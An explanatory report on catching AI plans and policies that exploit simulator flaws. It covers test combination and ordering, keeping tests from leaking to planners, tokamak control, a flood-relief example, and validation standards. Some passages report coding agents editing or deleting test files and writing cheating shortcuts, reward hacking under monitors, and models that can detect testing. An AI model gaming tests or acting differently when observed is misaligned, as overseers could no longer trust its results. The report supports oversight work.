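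Some developers build a digital twin, a detailed simulator of one particular machine, to test on instead of the machine itself. According to *Two is Better Than One*, building one can take up to five years. The twin is also still a simulator, so it can have flaws of its own. The evidence about detection methods therefore comes mostly from fields where real trials are easy to run, which are the fields that need the methods least.

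### What a second test adds

Suppose 20 percent of the plans on a shortlist are exploits, and a test catches 80 percent of exploits but also rejects 10 percent of sound plans. For 1,000 plans, the numbers are:

| | Exploits left | Sound plans left | Share of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| After one test | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |
| After a second, independent test | 8 | 648 | 1.2% |
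| After a second test with the same blind spot | 40 | 648 | 5.8% |

A second test with the same blind spot as the first leaves the staff slightly worse off than one test, because it catches no more exploits and the only additional plans it rejects are sound. It also makes the staff more confident in the remaining plans, since each has passed two tests.

These percentages depend heavily on the share of exploits before testing. In the earlier example of a top-10 shortlist from a fast combat model, about 87 percent of the plans were exploits. Among plans that passed the same test, about 60 percent would still be exploits, and a second independent test would lower that to about 25 percent.

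Requiring plans to pass both tests also rejects 152 of the 800 sound plans. A staff could keep most of them by rejecting only plans that fail both tests, but then 72 of the 864 accepted plans (8.3 percent) would be exploits, which is worse than using one test. It is better to investigate a plan that fails a test than to reject it automatically.

Real pairs of tests are rarely independent, and rarely share all their blind spots. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out what happens in between. Let a(i) be the probability that test A misses fault i, and b(i) the same for test B. Even if the tests don't influence each other, the share of faults that both miss is

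average of a(i) · b(i) = (average of a) · (average of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive if the faults that are hard for A to find also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. If we repeat A instead of running B, the covariance becomes the variance of a, which is never negative. Repeating a test therefore always does worse than it would if the two runs missed faults independently, unless every fault is equally hard to find.

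In the example, suppose three-quarters of the exploits use numerical errors and a quarter use a missing constraint. Test A reruns plans with random friction and mass. It misses 5 percent of the numerical exploits and 65 percent of the constraint exploits, or 20 percent overall. If the tester repeats it with new random values, about 11 percent of exploits pass both times, instead of the 4 percent expected if the two results were independent. The final share of exploits is then 3.2 percent. Suppose test B misses 25 percent of the numerical exploits but only 5 percent of the constraint exploits. B also misses 20 percent overall, but fewer than 2 percent of exploits pass both A and B, and the final share is about 0.5 percent.

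Littlewood and colleagues applied the formula to an experiment in which 27 students looked for planted faults in railway signalling programs by reading the code and 36 by running tests. Some faults were hard for only one group, including one that escaped 94 percent of the testers but only 15 percent of the code readers. The researchers calculated from such figures that two code readers would miss 24.4 percent of the faults, two testers 30.6 percent, and one of each 18.9 percent. The mixed pair would have missed 20.6 percent if the two methods missed faults independently, so the methods complemented each other. The study had only 16 faults, and in one of the two programs the mixed pair did slightly worse than it would have under independence.

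Running tests A and B once each never misses more than the average of running A twice and running B twice. This is because (a − b)² is never negative, so a · b is at most the average of a² and b². If repeating A works as well as repeating B, running one of each is at least as good as repeating either.

### Few studies compare methods on the same plans

No study seems to have run all four methods on one set of learned exploits. Zhou and colleagues come closest, using changed settings, a second engine, human raters and a real robot to study the same kind of error. Repairing the engine raised the rank correlation between simulated and real results from 0.40 to 0.97, though for only five models. But the errors mostly made policies fail, so the study can't be used to estimate how often each method would catch a policy that had learned to exploit them.

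Zhou and colleagues also compared several alarms on the same 4,800 episodes, setting each to flag 15.9 percent of them. They estimate that SimuGuard's three-stage detector caught 84 percent of the real artifacts, while an alarm for high speed caught 65 percent and an alarm for deep overlap caught 34 percent. Most of the flags from each alarm were false.

Singh compared ways to check learned simulators and found that running a trusted policy inside each simulator ranked the simulators better than short-range prediction error did. Singh also tested an alarm that checks during a run whether the predicted joint angles change as the predicted joint speeds imply. This alarm can miss errors because a simulated robot can move consistently and still be in the wrong place. It scored 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

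For self-driving cars, *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* compared three ways of searching for roads on which a lane-keeping system fails. Of the failures found in a single simulator, 47 percent also occurred in other simulators. Searching separately in two simulators and combining the results raised this to 65 percent, and running every road in both during the search raised it to 70 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from adding a second simulator rather than from how the two were combined. In *Two is Better Than One*, two simulators together predicted failures better than either alone, but the failures they were checked against came from a digital twin of a small model car.

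*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) offers a more direct comparison, from programming. The researchers gave three coding agents 154 hard problems and let them see and edit most of the tests. To detect cheating, they used hidden tests, an alarm for edited test files, and language models that read the solutions. People reviewed whatever these methods flagged.

On the 145 problems with clear answers, nine solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Two were cheats, three were shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts. Three other shortcuts passed both the visible and hidden tests. The file alarm caught one agent changing a test script, but it also went off when the same agent deleted test files after solving the problem correctly. The language models did best. GPT-5 missed none of the known cases on these problems and raised one false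 alarm.

GPT-5's perfect record calls for some caution because it covers only 12 known cases. Apart from spot checks, people reviewed only flagged solutions, so a cheat that every method missed would count as honest work. The result may also not carry over to robots or aircraft, because a reader can see an answer copied into a program but can't find a trick by reading the millions of numbers in a neural policy.

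### Which test to run first

If a plan has to pass every test, the order of the tests affects the total testing time but not which plans survive. In the example, each test rejects 240 of the first 1,000 plans. If one test takes a minute per plan and the other takes an hour, running the quick test first takes about 777 hours, and running it second takes about 1,013. More generally, if a test takes c hours per plan and rejects a share r of plans, the test with the smallest c/r should go first.

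By that rule, automatic alarms come first, then reruns, then a second simulator, and finally real trials. Gabor and colleagues similarly suggest using hidden tests as a low-effort first filter before language models read the solutions. A filter with many false alarms saves effort only if the sound plans it rejects are easy to replace.

Expert review doesn't fit neatly into this order because an expert's time is expensive, but somebody has to work out what a plan's success depends on before a tester can choose which setting to change or which second simulator to use. For a few important plans, it makes sense to have an expert spend an hour on this at the start and another judging the results at the end.

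### Keeping a test away from the planner

The 80 percent in the example applies to exploits that the planner found without the test. The figure means much less if the planner can try again whenever a plan fails. If it submits ten different exploits, each with an independent 20 percent chance of passing, at least one will pass 89 percent of the time. A planner that learns from its rejections will need fewer attempts.

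*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a test's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it held up as part of the reward, and that tests whose errors followed no pattern held up better.

Domain randomization weakens later tests that vary the same parameters. A policy trained with many values of friction will probably pass a rerun with different friction, because it has already trained under similar conditions. Randomization is still worth using because it produces more robust policies, but the final check then has to change something that stayed fixed in training.

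Developers can also leak a test by retraining a policy after it fails in the second simulator. A team can limit this by reserving at least one test for final approval, reporting only whether a plan passed, and counting how often anyone uses that test. After many uses, the team needs a new one.

### What repairs leave behind

Repairing a flaw after a test exposes it helps, but it also changes how useful the test is. Suppose a simulator has 100 flaws a planner could exploit, and the tests can detect exploits of 80 of them. Each new search finds one of the flaws at random, and the team repairs every flaw the tests reveal.

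| Repairs so far | Flaws left | Flaws the tests can't see | Share of new exploits caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80% |
| 40 | 60 | 20 | 67% |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 0% |

The simulator is much better after 80 repairs, but the tests no longer catch any exploits. Suppose exploits now make up 10 percent of the shortlist instead of 20. Staff who still believe the tests catch 80 percent of exploits would expect 2.4 percent of the approved plans to be exploits. The true share is 11 percent, twice as high as when the simulator was at its worst. A long run of plans that pass every test could therefore mean either that the exploits are gone or that the only ones left are exploits the tests can't detect.

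Repairing the simulator can also create new flaws, as the Traveller organisers found when they rewrote their rules. Penalising the planner for whatever an alarm flags is riskier, because the original flaw is still there. If the alarm goes off at 10 metres per second, for example, the search can settle on a version of the exploit that moves at 9.9.

A team can measure its tests again by planting flaws, as the game testers at EA and Riot did, and counting how many the tests reveal. Besides wrong numbers, the planted flaws should include missing rules and shared assumptions, which tend to remain after repairs. The count still covers only flaws that somebody thought to plant.

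## Overseeing AI-generated plans before real use

Most of the evidence about exploits comes from games and robots, but people also want AI plans for supply routes, evacuations and battles. The case for using the same detection methods there has four premises:

1. The planner chose the plan for its simulated score.
2. The simulator has errors that could affect that score.
3. A reviewer can rerun the plan with parts of the simulator changed.
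4. The reviewer has evidence that the planner did not optimise against.

Any plan chosen for its score in a flawed simulator may exploit the simulator's flaws. To find out, a reviewer has to be able to rerun the plan and compare it with fresh evidence. That isn't possible in every field where the problem occurs, as this rough comparison suggests.

| | Chosen by simulated score? | Likely errors | Can the reviewer rerun it? | Fresh evidence |
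|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory and robot control | Yes, if the policy trained in simulation | Contact, friction, delays | Yes, thousands of times | Plenty, from trials on the machine |
| Logistics | Yes, if software searched a model of the network | Missing steps, such as queues | Yes | Good for regular routes, poor for new ones |
| Emergency response | Often | Missing steps, and how people react | Yes, but time is short | Little, because disasters are rare and differ |
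| Military operations | Yes, for a search like SCEPTER's | All of these, and the enemy | Yes, unless human umpires decided the outcome | Very little |

The first premise fails if a language model writes one plan in answer to a request, because no search has selected that plan for exploiting a simulator's errors. The plan may still be bad, like the DASH plan that used an infrared weapon in cloudy weather. If the model writes 300 plans and a simulator is used to pick the best, the premise holds.

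To rerun a plan, a reviewer needs the simulator, its settings and its random seeds. Ideally, the reviewer also has the planner, so that the planner can adapt to a corrected simulator. A buyer who receives only a plan and its score cannot rerun the plan or see how the planner would adapt.

The hardest part is often finding evidence that wasn't used to build the simulator. A delivery company may have years of records, but if its engineers built the simulator from them, the simulator will match them even if it is wrong about other things. Records from later months are a better test.

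### Controlling a fusion plasma

All four premises held in a project on nuclear fusion. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that it conducts electricity. The plasma is unstable, so a controller has to keep adjusting the magnets. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022) describes a policy trained to do this for TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. The policy reads the magnetic sensors and sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

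The team knew their simulator was unreliable under certain conditions. When a training run reached these conditions, the program stopped the run and gave the policy a large penalty, so the policy learned to avoid them. The team enforced operating limits, such as the maximum current in a coil, in the same way.

The team also used penalties to handle a fault in the real power supplies. When the current in a coil changes direction and the controller commands too little voltage, the supply can get stuck at zero. The simulation modelled only a delay and some offsets in the supplies. Instead of adding the fault to the simulation, the team penalised currents near zero, and the policy learned to pass through zero with a higher voltage.

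A planner can settle just outside the limit, as it can with an alarm, so the team still needed runs on the real machine. They also varied the plasma's resistance, pressure and current profile during training, within ranges taken from earlier experiments.

On TCV, a conventional controller created the plasma and handed control to the policy after less than a tenth of a second. The policy then changed the plasma's current, position and shape over about a second, without retraining. Its typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the current and 0.75 centimetres in the shape, within the goals of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. Other policies produced more difficult shapes, including two plasmas in the vessel at once.

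Degrave and colleagues don't claim that the controllers are safe on every machine. They recommend a simpler backup controller or an automatic shutdown for machines that can't tolerate certain disruptions. A disruption, a sudden collapse of the plasma, can damage a tokamak, and training in a simulator cannot guarantee that none will happen.

### Better in simulation, worse on the machine

A follow-up paper, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023), shows why the real runs were still necessary. It compared three controllers that had to hold a plasma in a fixed shape for one second.

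| Controller | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.688 cm | 1.209 cm |
| Updated training | 0.350 cm | 0.698 cm |
| Updated training and a stricter reward | 0.178 cm | 0.863 cm |

The stricter reward halved the simulated error but raised the real one by 24 percent. This looks like an exploit, but with only one run per controller it could be chance. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's resistance in that run was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the third controller handled it less well. A tester could check this by running the last two controllers in the simulator with the resistance from the real run. If the third controller did worse, its weakness would be sensitivity to resistance, and the simulator might be fine. If it still did better, a simulator error would be more likely.

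The same team also anticipated an exploit. To save time, they split long simulated runs into shorter ones, each starting with fresh coil currents. A policy could have learned to push the coils too hard because the currents would soon reset. The team ran the whole task from start to finish in some copies of the simulator and saw no such problem.

In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) introduced a controller in stages on a larger tokamak, DIII-D in San Diego. They let their policy take over in the last part of a run, after other scientists had finished their experiments. In the first test, they kept the usual fast stabiliser on. In the next run, they extended the policy's control from 0.5 to 3 seconds and switched the stabiliser off partway through, with no noticeable effect on control.

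In that run, however, the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall, partly because the real plasma was under higher pressure than in the policy's training, where the plasma had cooled during every run. The team trained new controllers on plasmas that kept a constant temperature throughout each run, and these controllers held the shape to within 1.5 centimetres.

Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, later trained a policy that follows changing shapes and tolerates failed sensors. It worked in two manoeuvres on DIII-D and in GSevolve, a second simulator. The two simulators may not be fully independent, because Subbotin and colleagues had copied GSevolve's model of the power electronics into theirs. If the newer version of their simulator still contains that model, a test in GSevolve can't reveal an error in it.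 Outsiders can also use another plasma simulator, TORAX, whose code was released in May 2024, according to a later update to Google DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022).

### What does not carry over

A run on TCV lasts a second or two, and if it fails, the team can usually fix something and try again. An evacuation plan may be used only once. The reviewer can test parts of it beforehand, for example by timing how long a bus takes to fill, but will not see them all work together until the real evacuation.

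New evidence from trials is less useful when a plan will face human opponents. Testing a plasma controller doesn't change how the plasma behaves later, but an enemy who observes a trial can prepare for the real attack. Exercises in which a country's own officers play the enemy avoid this problem, but they show only how those officers would respond.

Some plans cannot be tested safely on a small scale. Nobody can test a plan for opening a dam by releasing a tenth of the flood, and even a partial missile strike cannot be undone.

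A simulator that is partly a language model is also harder to correct. In ordinary code, a reviewer can edit the line that sets a truck's unloading time, but with a language model the reviewer can only state the correct time in the prompt and check whether the answers reflect it. The company that runs the model may also update it after the review but before the plan is used. When a general-purpose model carries out the plan, a trial may be less informative because such models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

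### A relief plan in which trucks unload instantly

An invented example shows how a review might go. After a flood, an agency has 40 trucks that carry 10 tonnes each, and it wants to deliver as much as possible in 12 hours. People can collect supplies from any distribution centre. The staff's plan sends ten trucks to each of four centres, a round trip of three hours including loading. An AI planner sends all 40 trucks to a fifth centre, a round trip of two hours. In the simulator, trucks unload instantly, so each truck makes four deliveries under the staff's plan and six under the AI's. The simulated total is 1,600 tonnes for the staff's plan and 2,400 for the AI's.

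The AI's plan wins by making more trips, so the reviewer first examines the assumptions that limit trips: driving time, drivers' hours, unloading time and the number of unloading bays. The reviewer changes these one at a time and scores both plans again.

| Change to the simulator | Staff's plan | AI's plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 t | 2,400 t |
| Driving takes 50 percent longer | 1,200 t | 1,600 t |
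| Drivers stop after 10 hours | 1,200 t | 2,000 t |
| Each centre has only two bays | 1,600 t | 2,400 t |
| Unloading takes 30 minutes | 1,200 t | 2,000 t |
| Two bays and 30 minutes | 1,200 t | 440 t |

No single change removes the AI's lead. Limiting the bays alone makes no difference, because trucks that unload instantly never block a bay. When unloading also takes time, the centre can unload only four trucks an hour. It completes 44 deliveries in the 11 hours after the first trucks arrive, while most of the fleet queues. A reviewer who tested only single changes would have approved the plan, so it is worth testing combinations of changes that affect the same step.

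With two bays per centre, the AI's plan is ahead only if a truck can unload in about 8 minutes or less. The reviewer now needs real data to check this, but doesn't need an exact unloading time. Location records from earlier floods would show how long trucks stood at the centres. If hardly any left within 20 minutes, the plan is an exploit.

If there are no such records, the agency can start with a small trial that sends four trucks to the fifth centre while the other 36 follow the staff's plan. The trial is easy to reverse because the four trucks can go elsewhere on their next trip. Closing the other four centres to free their workers would be harder to reverse.

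The trial could still mislead the agency by making the AI's plan look excellent in tonnes delivered. Even if unloading takes half an hour, four trucks rarely have to queue, so each makes five deliveries, compared with three for the other trucks. The reviewer has to time the unloading and work out what would happen with 40 trucks. Writing down the simulator's prediction before the trial helps. In this case, the prediction is that each truck leaves the moment it arrives.

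The review also shows that ten trucks are enough to keep both bays at the fifth centre busy all day. Sending ten there and 30 to the other centres delivers 1,340 tonnes, 140 more than the staff's plan. The reviewer's table and timings could go into a safety case, a written argument that the plan is safe enough to use.

### Existing rules for validating simulations

A US Department of Defense instruction (DoD, 2024) requires officials to accredit each simulation for a specific intended use, with more effort where the risk is greater. For example, accrediting the relief simulator to estimate a convoy's fuel needs would not cover using it to choose a delivery plan. The instruction also makes the Defense Intelligence Agency the final authority on how simulations represent foreign forces, but this does not provide data on how a real enemy would respond to a new plan.

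A DoD manual for testing new military systems, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), forbids testers to validate a simulation with data used to build it. They must predict the result of a live test, run the test, and use the result to improve the simulation. They must also describe any important conditions they will not vary, and contracts should give the government access to the contractor's simulation tools. These rules support the premises about fresh evidence and rerunning a plan.

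For conditions without live data, the manual suggests sensitivity analysis, comparison with a more detailed model, and expert review. These closely match three of the four detection methods, but the manual's examples do not include the fourth, an adversary that searches for failures. The manual also says that officials may have to refuse accreditation for conditions without live data.

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) requires a warning on results from outside a simulation's validated conditions. The warning must include the limit, how far the user exceeded it, and the likely consequences. If engineers had validated the relief simulator for up to ten trucks per centre, the AI's plan to put 40 at one centre would have triggered the warning, even if nobody had thought about unloading. However, the standard is mandatory only where a programme adopts it, and it sets no minimum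 level of credibility.

NASA's (2026) handbook explains how to apply the standard when the simulator is an AI model. A fast model trained on a slower one inherits all of its assumptions and adds limitations of its own. This is also a risk with the model BAE built for SCEPTER. The training data should include abnormal conditions, unlike Singh's recording of a robot that never fell. The handbook excludes most generative AI tools, so it gives little help with a language model that acts as umpire.

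These rules are mainly for judging whether a simulator is accurate enough for its purpose. A simulator that is accurate for nearly all plans can pass, so the winning plan still needs its own review.

### Does review cancel the planner's speed?

One objection to review is that it removes the speed that people use AI planners for. A plan that arrives in eight seconds is of little use if approval takes a day and the situation has changed by then.

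However, engineers can validate the simulator, collect unloading times and set up automatic alarms before the emergency, leaving only the checks on the particular plan. The tools in the second DASH sprint were fast enough that reviewers could have spent 15 minutes on checks and still finished before the people did.

If the plan is a policy, one review can cover many decisions. For example, a plasma controller issues 10,000 commands each second, and nobody approves them individually. The team tests the policy beforehand and can keep a backup ready, so the review doesn't slow the controller during the run.

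The agency in the relief example can also follow the staff's plan during the review. If the AI's plan were as good as its score, a two-hour delay would reduce deliveries by about 133 tonnes, a sixth of the plan's 800-tonne lead. If the plan is an exploit, following it all day would deliver 760 tonnes less than the staff's plan. A review that reliably catches exploits is therefore worth the delay if the chance of an exploit is above about 15 percent. That threshold is higher if the staff would notice the queue and redirect the trucks after a few hours, and lower if the plan can't be undone.

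The objection is strongest when people will use a plan only once and must decide on it within minutes, especially if waiting is also dangerous. They may have time only for the automatic alarms and a few reruns. In that case, they can favour a plan that stays within the simulator's validated conditions, or one whose first step they can reverse.
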